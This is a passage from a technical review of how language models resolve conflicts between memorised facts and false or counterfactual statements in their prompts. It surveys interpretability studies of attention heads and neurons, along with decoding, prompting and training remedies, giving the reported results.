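Kim and colleagues suggest that instruction data rewards staying close to the text in the prompt, which would help explain why assistants nearly always repeat a single counterfactual statement while base models often don't. They tested part of this idea by giving their own small models a short second round of training on 1,000 invented people. Training on consistent text made a model rely less on memory, while training on text with false details made it rely more on memory, especially for facts it knew well.

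Instruction training doesn't always have this effect. In tests by Fouilhé and colleagues, post-training lowered the share of memorised answers about official languages by 31.8 points in Qwen3, but raised it by 10 points in the instruction-trained version of Ministral-3. This may be because the two companies' post-training texts differ in how often the right response contradicts the prompt, but outside researchers can't check because neither company has published those texts.

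## What inside the network decides between memory and prompt?

When a prompt contains the claim that London is the capital of Poland, the network computes scores for both "London" and "Warsaw", and the higher score usually determines the answer. Researchers have traced the two scores through small models and reversed the outcome by changing as little as one component. But a component that raises the score of the remembered answer in one prompt can raise the score of the prompt's answer in another, and most of this work examines the choice of a single word.

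### Heads, feed-forward layers and the residual stream

A transformer represents each token as a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, and updates it layer by layer. Each layer adds to the list twice. First, its attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, for example from "London" to the end of the prompt. Then a feed-forward layer, which many researchers believe stores factual knowledge, processes each token separately. The state of token $i$ after layer $\ell$ is

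$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell},$$

where $a$ is the contribution of the heads and $m$ that of the feed-forward layer. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's state into a score, or logit, for every token it could output next. Because that state is a sum, researchers can estimate how much each head added to "London" and how much to "Warsaw".

The logit lens applies this last conversion at an earlier layer, which shows the word the model would produce if it stopped there. Cheng and colleagues used it to track the change from "languages" to "Japanese" in the Honda example. The logit lens can mislead in early layers, where the information may not yet be in a form that the last step can convert.

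The logit lens shows what information can be read from the network, but not whether that information affects the answer. To test for an effect, researchers switch off an attention head or multiply its output by some factor and see whether the answer changes. Causal tracing instead garbles part of the prompt, such as "Poland", then restores one internal state from an undamaged run. If the model again answers "Warsaw", that state carried the information needed for that answer.

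*Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) cites a causal-tracing study that located facts in GPT-2's middle feed-forward layers. This doesn't fit well with Augenstein's report that removing most feed-forward neurons barely changed a model's predictions on tasks such as fact checking. Exactly where a fact is stored is therefore less certain than how it reaches the answer.

### How "Warsaw" and "London" reach the answer

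Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, traced how GPT-2 XL, an older model with 48 layers and 1,200 attention heads, processes prompts like "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:". They used only questions that the model answered correctly without the false statement, and disabled parts of a few neighbouring layers at a time.

The results suggest that early feed-forward layers first add information to the words of the prompt. Attention heads then carry the question's relation ("capital") to the final token, followed by its country. In the second half of the network, other heads bring in the two possible answers. "London" comes from that word in the prompt, while "Warsaw" comes largely from "Poland" in the false statement and partly from "Poland" in the question.

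The false statement therefore supports both answers, since it supplies "London" but also mentions Poland, which leads the model to "Warsaw". When GPT-2 XL was going to answer from memory, blocking its access to "London" made "Warsaw" more likely, and blocking its access to the first "Poland" made "Warsaw" less likely.

*Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) found two attention heads in the smallest GPT-2 that carry the country's name to the final token. One of them can't turn a country into its capital, so at least part of that step must happen elsewhere.

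Ortu and colleagues used the logit lens on the same small model, which has 12 layers. The scores of both answers rose through the network, and the stated answer pulled ahead after the fifth layer. Fouilhé and colleagues repeated this kind of measurement on their 31 models, using 500 prompts for each condition. At every layer they calculated

$$\Delta_\ell = \log P(\text{stated capital}) - \log P(\text{real capital}).$$

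In every model family, the two answers separated clearly only in the second half of the network. This result alone doesn't show when the choice between them is made, because the lens could miss an earlier choice that isn't yet expressed as a word. But Jin and colleagues also found, by intervening, that the heads bringing in the answers act late.

### Memory heads and context heads

Yu and colleagues were among the first to look for individual attention heads that promote either the memorised answer or the one in the prompt. They tested all 384 heads of Pythia-1.4b on 200 prompts and identified a memory head, which raised the score of the real capital, and an in-context head, which raised the score of the capital stated in the prompt. Jin and colleagues found similar groups of heads in GPT-2 XL and suggested that each head promotes only memory or only the prompt. They then removed the heads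 that promote one source to make eight models rely on the other.

Ortu and colleagues used prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The attention heads that favoured "Apple" mostly attended to "Google", and they lowered the score of "Google" rather than raising that of "Apple". A model can therefore give the real-world answer because it suppresses the copied word, without any head retrieving the fact more strongly.

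| Study | Model | Change to the network | Answer that became more common | Before, after (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Pythia-1.4b | Multiply the output of one memory head by −0.7 | Stated capital | 26, 86 |
| Jin and colleagues | Average of eight models | Remove context heads | Real capital | 50, 94 |
| Jin and colleagues | Average of eight models | Remove memory heads | Stated capital | 50, 89 |
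| Ortu and colleagues | GPT-2 small | Multiply attention to the stated answer by 5 in two heads | Real-world answer | 4, 50 |
| Ortu and colleagues | Pythia-6.9B | The same in three heads | Real-world answer | 30, 50 |

These are large effects for such small changes, but the labels are too strong. Multiplying a head's output by −0.7 reverses its effect, which is more than switching it off. The memory head that Yu and colleagues found mostly promotes geographical words. When they applied the same change to facts from other fields, the model gave both the stated and the real-world answers less often and other answers more often, so the head seems to deal with geography rather than memory in general.

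In the experiment, a country's frequency in the training text no longer affected which capital the model gave once the memory head was reversed, which suggests that the frequency effect depends on that head. However, only 4 percent of answers were still the real capital, which left little for frequency to influence.

### When the fact is in the question

*On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the main results of Ortu and colleagues but found problems with the prompts. Ortu and colleagues meant to include only facts that each model knew, yet GPT-2 small's top prediction was correct for 5,179 of its 10,000 facts. After removing the other facts, Dotsinski and colleagues still found that the change to two attention heads raised the share of real-world answers from 5 to 46 percent.

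A more serious problem is that over half the prompts concerned cars or computers, and many of these products' names include the maker's name. A model that says Microsoft developed "Microsoft Office 2007" may be copying from the question. After the change to the heads, GPT-2 gave the real-world answer more often than the stated one only for prompts about cars, computers and telecommunications.

Rewording the prompt worked about as well as changing the heads. When the second sentence became a question, such as "What company developed iPhone?", GPT-2 gave the real-world answer half the time. With both changes, it gave the answer stated in the prompt for only 175 of 4,329 prompts, but for about 1,400 it gave neither that answer nor the real-world one.

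The opening word "Redefine" made little difference. Replacing it with "Fact Check" lowered the share of real-world answers from 5 to 3 percent. So GPT-2 was probably completing a repeated sentence rather than accepting a redefinition.

In the newer Llama 3.1 8B, Dotsinski and colleagues found only one attention head that strongly favoured the answer stated in the prompt. Switching it off, or strengthening two heads that favoured the real-world answer, raised the share of real-world answers from 15 to only 22 percent. Either the choice between the two answers depends on more heads in Llama, or the logit lens fails to find the important ones.

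### Heads that change sides

Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, tested whether a head keeps its role when the false statement takes a different form. They built the six sets of facts, later called ParaConflict, that Fouilhé and colleagues used. Each fact comes with a single sentence stating a false answer and a coherent paragraph supporting that same answer.

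In Gemma-2b, they picked the four heads whose removal most increased the probability of the stated answer after a single sentence. With the paragraph, removing two of the four lowered that probability instead, by 13 and 17 percentage points. (Li and colleagues call the four "context heads", although heads whose removal helps the stated answer would count as memory heads for Jin and colleagues. The reversal is the same under either label.)

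Li and colleagues also switched off whole attention and feed-forward blocks. Only 6 of the 26 attention blocks and one feed-forward block made the real answer more likely whether the prompt contained no conflict, a conflicting sentence or a conflicting paragraph.

Interventions that help separately can also interfere with each other. After a false paragraph, the real answer had a probability of 3 percent. Removing the head whose removal helped most raised this to 12 percent, and removing the top three raised it to 24 percent, but removing the top ten raised it to only 14 percent. This is probably because each removal changes the input to later heads, so they no longer behave as they did when the researchers tested them alone.

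A small mathematical model shows how one head could serve both purposes. Li and colleagues describe a two-layer transformer that can recall facts and copy words from the prompt, with its second layer doing both jobs. When a prompt calls for both, the model gives the stored fact if

$$e^{C_2} C_4 > e^{C_1} C_3,$$

and otherwise copies. $C_1$ and $C_2$ set how strongly the head attends to the word it could copy and to the subject of the stored fact. $C_3$ and $C_4$ set how much each of these raises the score of its answer.

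The attention strengths are exponents, so small changes in them have large effects. If $C_3$ and $C_4$ are equal and $C_2$ rises from one below $C_1$ to one above it, recall goes from 2.7 times weaker than copying to 2.7 times stronger. This could help explain why changing a few words can reverse a real model's answer. Li and colleagues expect the strengths to depend partly on the number of training examples, which would fit the effect of a country's frequency. They show that training can produce such a layer, but only in a greatly simplified network.

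JuICE, their method for controlling real models, runs the prompt twice. The first run records the outputs of a few heads that had consistent effects in all three situations, and the second adds scaled copies of those outputs. Because the first run is unmodified, changing one head's output doesn't affect the outputs recorded from the others.

JuICE raised Gemma-2b's share of real-world answers from 11.3 to 75.3 percent after a false sentence and from 0.2 to 73.4 percent after a false paragraph. Without any conflict, the model got 78.1 percent right, so it still had nearly all of these facts while repeating the falsehoods. A single-run version reached only 59.4 and 52.7 percent. Li and colleagues chose the heads using four examples about capitals, yet the method also worked for facts about athletes, authors and companies. Some heads therefore have a fairly general influence, even if many switch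 between favoring memory and favoring the prompt.

### Neurons that hold back copying

Attention heads may not be the only components involved. Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025, *Context Copying Modulation*) studied entropy neurons, a tiny group in the last feed-forward layer that mainly affects how evenly the model spreads probability over possible next tokens. They fixed these neurons at their average values while five models completed prompts such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of".

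This changed the type of answer (stated, memorised or neither) in only 0.1 to 1.0 percent of cases. In three models, the effect was larger than that of at least 98 percent of random groups of neurons, but in the other two it was larger than that of only 91 and 92.5 percent.

Tighidet and colleagues conclude that entropy neurons hold back copying from the prompt in favour of memory, but their detailed figures support only part of this. In four of the five models, when these neurons were ablated, 2.0 to 6.2 percent of the answers that had matched neither the prompt nor memory changed to the prompt's answer, compared with less than 1 percent for random neurons. But switches from the memorised answer to the prompt's answer were more common than with random neurons only in Phi-1.5 and Mistral-7B, and were rarer in the other three models. The neurons do seem to restrain copying, but often in favour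 of an answer other than the memorised one.

### A rumour about purple grass

A model must also internally represent how firmly the prompt states its claim, because firmness affects the answer. In *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026) compared firm claims, such as "The grass is definitely purple", with hedged ones, such as "There is an unverified rumor that the grass is purple". Qwen2.5-7B followed the prompt for 90 percent of the firm claims and 14 percent of the hedged ones.

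To find what inside the model accounts for this difference, they compared its internal states for authoritative and doubtful true statements. This gave them a direction in the residual stream that tracks authority. They then swapped only the part of the state along that direction between matched false statements.

Shih and colleagues report that the exchange reproduced 68 percent of the effect of authority in Qwen, 56 percent in Llama and 30 percent in OLMo. However, their measure adds together the results of making firm statements look doubtful and making doubtful ones look firm, so reproducing the full effect in both cases would score 200 percent. On average, each exchange produced only 15 to 34 percent of the full effect. Random directions had almost no effect, so the signal does contribute to the choice, but much of the effect must come from something else.

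The direction is also less general than it first appears. A direction learned from questions about colours had only 15 percent as much effect on questions about materials as a direction learned from the materials questions. In another test, a direction learned from facts about states distinguished firm from doubtful statements about countries almost perfectly, yet changing it in any single layer hardly affected the answers. Finding a signal in a network doesn't show that the network uses it. The same method could show whether models represent "suppose" differently from a plain assertion, and whether that difference affects their answers.

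Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026), in *To Copy or Not to Copy*, looked for a more general switch between copying from the prompt and recalling from memory in three models with 1 to 2 billion parameters. They took the average difference between a model's internal states for relevant and irrelevant sentences containing a false answer, then added it to those states or subtracted it from them. Making a model copy took a change only a tenth as strong as making it recall. Copying could be triggered at several places in the prompt, while recall could be restored only at the false answer, and restoring it tended to disrupt the model's language.

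Farahani and colleagues conclude that copying from the prompt is easier to induce than recall from memory. This agrees with Yu and colleagues, whose interventions on Pythia-1.4b raised the share of real capitals only from 43 to about 50 percent. But Farahani and colleagues use "easier" to describe the strength of the change, not its success rate. At best, Gemma2-2B recalled the true answer to 66 percent of PopQA questions when they pushed it towards memory, and copied the false answer on 34 percent when they pushed it towards the prompt. Their instructions also told the models to copy an answer from the context if there was one, which may have made copying easier to trigger.

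### From one word to a chain of reasoning

These findings help explain several results about single answers. If the stated and memorised words have similar scores late in the network, a slight change in the prompt's wording can change which one scores higher. Ortu and colleagues also found that models kept the real-world answer more often when the two words were similar in meaning. In the most similar tenth of pairs, Pythia-6.9B did so nearly 45 percent of the time. That fits an account based on associations, since similar words tend to occur in similar contexts.

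The findings explain much less about failures of reasoning. The Eiffel Tower question requires a model to combine the premise with a stored fact, which a study of "Warsaw" against "London" doesn't test. Such a study also can't explain why most wrong answers about fictitious documents in *MemoReason* were neither the stated answer nor the real one. Dotsinski and colleagues removed prompts that produced a third answer because they wanted to study the competition between the other two.

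Models that reason at length complicate this further, because a remark in their reasoning that London is really in England could strengthen "Warsaw" many steps later. A trace of the final word would then show which answer the model favored but miss the earlier remark that led to it. Fouilhé and colleagues included reasoning models in their logit-lens test, but they measured the models' preference immediately after the question.

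## Which changes to prompts, decoding or training reduce these errors?

Researchers can make a model rely more on its memory or on the prompt by altering its attention heads, but they need access to the network and must decide which source to favour. Most remedies instead change the prompt, the training data or the rule for choosing the next token (decoding). Remedies also help test explanations, because a supposed cause becomes more credible if removing it makes the errors rarer. Recent assistants respond strongly to an instruction that names the source to use. Special decoding makes smaller models follow their prompts more often, but they still get many answers wrong, and a model that follows its prompt more closely also follows false prompts more closely.

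### Subtracting the familiar answer

CoDA, a decoding method from Zhang and colleagues, targets knowledge overshadowing, as when a model ignores "African" in a request for a famous African researcher in machine learning. It identifies any effect the ignored word still has on the model's predictions and amplifies it.

It first deletes words from the prompt one at a time to find one that the model seems to have ignored. It then compares the model's next-token probabilities for the full prompt $X$ and the shortened prompt $X'$. Among tokens at least 1 percent as likely as the top one, it picks the token with the highest score:

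$$\text{score}(y) = \log p(y \mid X) - \log p(y \mid X').$$

Here is an example with invented probabilities, treating each name as a single token. Moustapha Cissé is a Senegalese researcher in machine learning.

| Candidate | Probability with "African" (percent) | Probability without it (percent) | Ratio | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | 30 | 40 | 0.75 | −0.29 |
| Moustapha Cissé | 6 | 0.5 | 12 | 2.48 |

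Ordinary decoding would choose Bengio. CoDA chooses Cissé, because "African" makes his name twelve times as likely. Only the ratio counts, so the 1 percent threshold has to keep out absurd words whose tiny probabilities happen to rise. (If a token passes the threshold only when "African" is present, CoDA subtracts a substitute value, which stops the score from becoming enormous.)

Zhang and colleagues tested CoDA on Llama-2-7b-chat and Mistral-7b. NQ-Swap uses the passages with swapped names from Longpre and colleagues' 2021 study. In MemoTrap, the model has to write familiar sayings with an unusual ending, such as "Better late than early". The questions in the last test are about the dates of invented events. The table gives the percentage of answers that exactly matched the expected one.

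| Test | Model | Ordinary decoding | Step-by-step reasoning | Most consistent of several answers | CoDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Swap | Llama | 8.5 | 19.2 | 9.4 | 26.8 |
| NQ-Swap | Mistral | 12.6 | 19.5 | 11.4 | 27.7 |
| MemoTrap proverbs | Llama | 28.8 | 30.1 | 27.6 | 41.9 |
| MemoTrap proverbs | Mistral | 31.3 | 35.2 | 32.6 | 42.5 |
| Dates of invented events | Llama | 41.4 | 40.4 | 40.2 | 65.0 |
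| Dates of invented events | Mistral | 39.5 | 37.0 | 37.9 | 61.2 |

CoDA's gains suggest that the unusual condition often affects the models' probabilities but too weakly, as the overshadowing account predicts. If the condition had no effect, CoDA would have nothing to amplify. The gains don't show that frequency in the training text caused the imbalance, because subtracting the familiar answer should help regardless of why that answer was too strong. Choosing the most consistent of several answers hardly helped and sometimes hurt, which makes sense if the same errors recur across answers rather than occurring at random.

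Even with CoDA, both models missed more than 70 percent of the NQ-Swap questions. Exact matching probably makes the models look worse than they are, since it rejects a correct name inside a longer sentence. The score that CoDA uses to find the ignored word is also weak, predicting hallucinations with an accuracy of only 18 to 53 percent, depending on the test.

CoDA also has to run the model on several versions of the prompt. On general tests with Llama-2-7B, it lowered accuracy from 75.6 to 73.8 percent on HellaSwag (everyday reasoning) and from 42.7 to 41.2 percent on MMLU (academic subjects). It made small gains on three other tests.

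### Removing the whole passage

The idea goes back to context-aware decoding, which Shi, Han and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Trusting Your Evidence*. Their method removes the entire passage $c$ instead of one word and compares the answers to the question $x$ with and without it:

$$q(y) \propto p(y \mid c,x)\left[\frac{p(y \mid c,x)}{p(y \mid x)}\right]^{\alpha}.$$

When $\alpha$ is zero, this is ordinary decoding. If we treat "African" as the passage in the earlier example, Bengio still scores higher than Cissé at $\alpha = 0.5$, by 0.26 to 0.21. At $\alpha = 1$, Cissé scores higher, by 0.72 to 0.23. Shi and colleagues used 0.5 for summaries and 1 for conflicts between a passage and the model's memory. In one of their examples, a passage lists Argentina's World Cup wins in 1978, 1986 and 2022, but LLaMA answers that the country has won two.

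On NQ-Swap's edited passages, the method raised LLaMA-30B's score from 9.6 to 37.7 percent. It also raised the score on the original passages from 23.8 to 34.0 percent, so about a third of the improvement on the edited passages may have come from closer reading in general rather than from overriding memory. FLAN-T5, a model already trained to follow instructions, had less to gain. Its 11-billion-parameter version improved from 73.0 to 77.1 percent on the edited passages but fell from 85.5 to 82.5 percent on the originals.

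### When the passage is false

A decoder that gives the passage more influence over the answer helps when the passage is right and the model's memory is wrong. Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested the reverse case in *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware*. They first checked which facts each of four models knew, then paired known facts with false passages and unknown facts with correct ones, using 400 questions of each kind.

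They describe the decoders with a single formula:

$$q_\tau(y) \propto p(y \mid x)^{1-\tau}\,p(y \mid c,x)^\tau.$$

At $\tau = 0$, the model answers from memory, and at $\tau = 1$ it decodes in the ordinary way. Context-aware decoding with $\alpha = 1$ corresponds to $\tau = 2$, which penalises whatever memory prefers. These are the percentages of correct answers for Llama3-8B:

| Decoding | Passage right, memory wrong | Passage wrong, memory right |
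|---|---|---|
| Memory only ($\tau = 0$) | 2 | 92 |
| Mixture ($\tau = 0.75$) | 71 | 18 |
| Ordinary ($\tau = 1$) | 59.5 | 4.5 |
| Context-aware ($\tau = 2$) | 21.8 | 0.8 |
| Adaptive ($\tau$ varies) | 75.0 | 33.3 |

No fixed setting does well in both columns. Jiang and colleagues stress that all the earlier contrastive decoders they tested scored below 3.5 percent on false passages, but these decoders only made an existing weakness slightly worse. With ordinary decoding, the four models scored only 1.0 to 5.3 percent, so they already followed false passages nearly every time.

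These decoding methods hurt accuracy more on questions where the model's memory and the passage agreed. Context-aware decoding lowered Llama3-8B's score on these questions from 64.8 to 21.3 percent, often because the model gave the right answer and then kept copying from the passage. Qwen2.5-7B instead stopped early, answering "Alexander" for Alexander Fleming. Exact matching counts such overlong or cut-off answers as wrong, which may explain why the method lowered scores here even when the passage was correct, while Shi and colleagues had found gains on correct passages.

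Jiang and colleagues' adaptive method, in the last row, checks at every token whether the model is more confident with the passage or without it. It then moves the probabilities towards the more confident side, and moves them further when the two disagree strongly. With this method, the four models correctly answered 15.8 to 33.3 percent of the questions with false passages. Three of the four lost 2 to 4 points on questions with correct passages, although Jiang and colleagues say the method did not sacrifice performance there. On ordinary search questions, Qwen2.5-7B's score fell from 60.4 to 48.4 percent.

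The model's confidence is also a poor guide to what the user wants. If someone writes "Suppose the capital of France is Lyon", the model's high confidence in Paris could lead the adaptive method to the wrong answer. The method also needs the model's token probabilities, so it doesn't work with a service that returns only text.

Other successors try to limit unnecessary interference. *CoCoA* (2025) varies the strength of the contrast, because a fixed strength over-corrects when passage and memory agree. *Mitigating Context-Memory Conflicts in LLMs through Dynamic Cognitive Reconciliation Decoding* (2026) first predicts whether there is a conflict and decodes normally if there isn't. *Accept or Repair* (2026) keeps the first answer if the passage supports it and otherwise repairs it. All three can leave a good answer unchanged, but when they intervene they still mostly favour the passage. In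 tests by Jiang and colleagues, CoCoA scored no higher than 1.5 percent on false passages.

### Naming the source in the prompt

A plain instruction has the largest measured effect of any remedy on recent assistants. In Jeripity Venkata's 450-question test, telling Claude and GPT-5.5 which source to use switched them almost completely between repeating the document's false answer and ignoring it, although DeepSeek mostly kept repeating it. The stronger assistants can therefore use either source for a single fact, and their main difficulty is identifying which one the user wants.

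*The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (2026) found that prompts asking for different degrees of reliance on the context also changed the format of the answers. Its scorer was more sensitive to some formats than to others, so the scores could not show how much the reliance itself had changed.

According to a survey of earlier work in *Accept or Repair*, models are also more faithful to a passage when the prompt asks about an opinion, such as what the passage's narrator believes, or includes worked examples with counterfactual answers. Asking about an opinion probably helps because a question about somebody's belief doesn't lead the model to correct that belief.

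Marking a premise as a supposition may not help. In the closest evidence, the Mandarin translation study, models followed a new word meaning less often when it was presented as a rule in a game than when it was given as a bare dictionary entry. Restating the unusual condition had mixed results. It helped in that study when the second copy came after the sentence to be translated, but it reduced overshadowing errors in only one of three older models.

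### Do written steps help?

Step-by-step reasoning gave Llama and Mistral much of the improvement that CoDA did on NQ-Swap, but it slightly lowered their scores on the dates of invented events. Its effect on newer models was also mixed. In the translation study, it helped GPT-5.5 ignore a new definition when told to, but did not help two Qwen models.

*The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning* (Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari, 2026) suggests one reason why written steps can backfire. The researchers trained copies of a small Qwen model to solve equations. One copy wrote out the current equation after every operation, and another listed only the operations. The first copy was more accurate and needed fewer training examples, because each of its steps depended only on the few lines before it.

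Writing every equation also made the model fragile. When Nadgir and colleagues replaced operations at random with a probability of 30 percent, the copy that wrote every equation solved 190 problems, compared with 428 for the copy that wrote none. The disturbed steps could all be undone, but the copy that wrote equations tended to carry a mistake from one into the next. A remark such as "London is really in England" in a model's reasoning about a counterfactual might mislead it in the same way. This is only an analogy, since the experiment contained no counterfactual premises and used a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

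### Asking the user

For ambiguous questions, a model can ask which reading the user intends. Baan and colleagues compared their method, which shows a model ten of its own answers, with a simple instruction to clarify, decline or answer. The instruction raised accuracy in all six models, by 4.4 points on average. It raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy from 59.1 to 67.4 percent, and showing it the ten answers added at most another 2.4 points. For Qwen3-8B, the instruction added only 1.5 points, while the best version of the full method added 27.1.

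Qwen gained mostly by declining questions, which don't count towards accuracy. It declined them because it often lacked the facts, which clarification can't supply. Gemini had more of the facts, so it benefited more from learning which reading the user meant.

The simple instruction also made Gemini's requests for clarification more accurate. Of the questions it asked for clarification on, 76.7 percent were ambiguous, compared with 63.9 percent when it was shown its own answers and 58.5 percent in the whole set. Showing Gemini ten conflicting answers seems to have led it to mistake uncertainty about the facts for ambiguity in the question.

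Asking for clarification adds a turn for the user, and the full method also requires the model to generate ten more answers. The results may somewhat overstate the benefit, because another copy of Gemini played the user and was given the exact intended reading.

### Training on passages the model needs

*Context-Parametric Inversion* (Goyal, Baek and colleagues, 2025) found that a model's reliance on the context first rises and then falls during instruction tuning, the part of post-training that uses pairs of instructions and good responses. The fall is unexpected, because this training ought to teach a model to use its prompt. The pattern appeared in Llama, Mistral and Pythia models and with three sets of training data.

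During instruction tuning of Llama2-7B, the share of answers that followed a counterfactual context rose from 30 to 60 percent and then fell to about 35, even as scores on standard tests kept improving. Adding "Answer the question based on the input context only" to the test prompt did not prevent the drop, so an instruction that works on recent assistants can fail on a small model. The final share is still slightly above the starting point. This is compatible with the finding by Kim and colleagues that instruction-tuned models follow false capitals given in the prompt more often than their base versions, since they only compared models before and after tuning.

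Goyal and colleagues trace the decline to training examples that a model can answer without the context. For example, a model needs a passage to learn that Emmy loved playing the violin, but it can recall the same fact about Einstein from memory. Early in training, examples like Emmy's produce the largest errors, so the model learns to use the context. After that, examples like Einstein's have more influence, and the model reduces its remaining error on them by relying on memory.

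They tested this explanation by changing the training data:

| Change to the training data | Did reliance on the context still fall? |
|---|---|
| Remove examples that name countries or capitals, then test on capitals | Yes |
| Keep only examples that include a context, about 30 percent of the data | Yes |
| Remove the quarter of examples whose answers were easiest to predict without the context | Barely |

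The first row shows that the model had not merely memorised the tested facts during tuning. The second makes it unlikely that a shortage of examples with a context caused the drop, or that the third change worked only because it left less data. The same filter also prevented the decline on SQuAD, a collection of reading-comprehension questions. The filter results are stronger evidence about cause than any of the decoding results, because Goyal and colleagues removed the supposed cause and the effect nearly disappeared. However, the filter also lowered the model's score on standard tests.

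The explanation seems to conflict with the experiments of Kim and colleagues, in which small models learned to follow the prompt from documents that never contradicted what they had already learned. The results probably differ because those models began training on the biographies before they had memorised them, so copying from the text improved their predictions, whereas Llama had already memorised facts like Einstein's hobby when instruction tuning began.

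Another remedy is to add counterfactual passages to the training data, so that answering from memory gives the wrong answer. Goyal and colleagues added passages with swapped names amounting to 10 percent of one data set. The model then followed altered biographies more often, but it got no better at ending famous quotations in unusual ways, and its accuracy on SQuAD fell from 76 to 62 percent. The model seems to have learned to handle one kind of passage rather than to accept counterfactuals in general. Updating only the weights that control attention helped with invented world events but not with biographies or quotations.

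Training for faithfulness can also damage other abilities. *Dancing in Chains* (2024) trained the assistant Vicuna-7B on tasks that depend on a supplied text. Its answers became more faithful, but its scores for following instructions fell by 37.9 percent. Its answers also became shorter, which explained only part of the drop.

*On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024) found that requests that depend on the context are rare in three common instruction datasets. Marking only those requests with a special token during training improved performance on tasks that require a supplied text. The token acts as a learned instruction to use the document, so someone still has to decide when to add it.

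Counterfactual training data don't teach a model when to trust a passage, because the passage is always the right source in these data. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) uses such data to strengthen a model's trust in retrieved documents, which is sensible only if the documents are reliable. The model would also need examples in which the passage is wrong and the right response is to say so. To learn the difference between a supposition and a mistake, it would need to see the same false sentence both after "suppose", with an answer that accepts it, and as a sincere claim, with an answer that corrects it.
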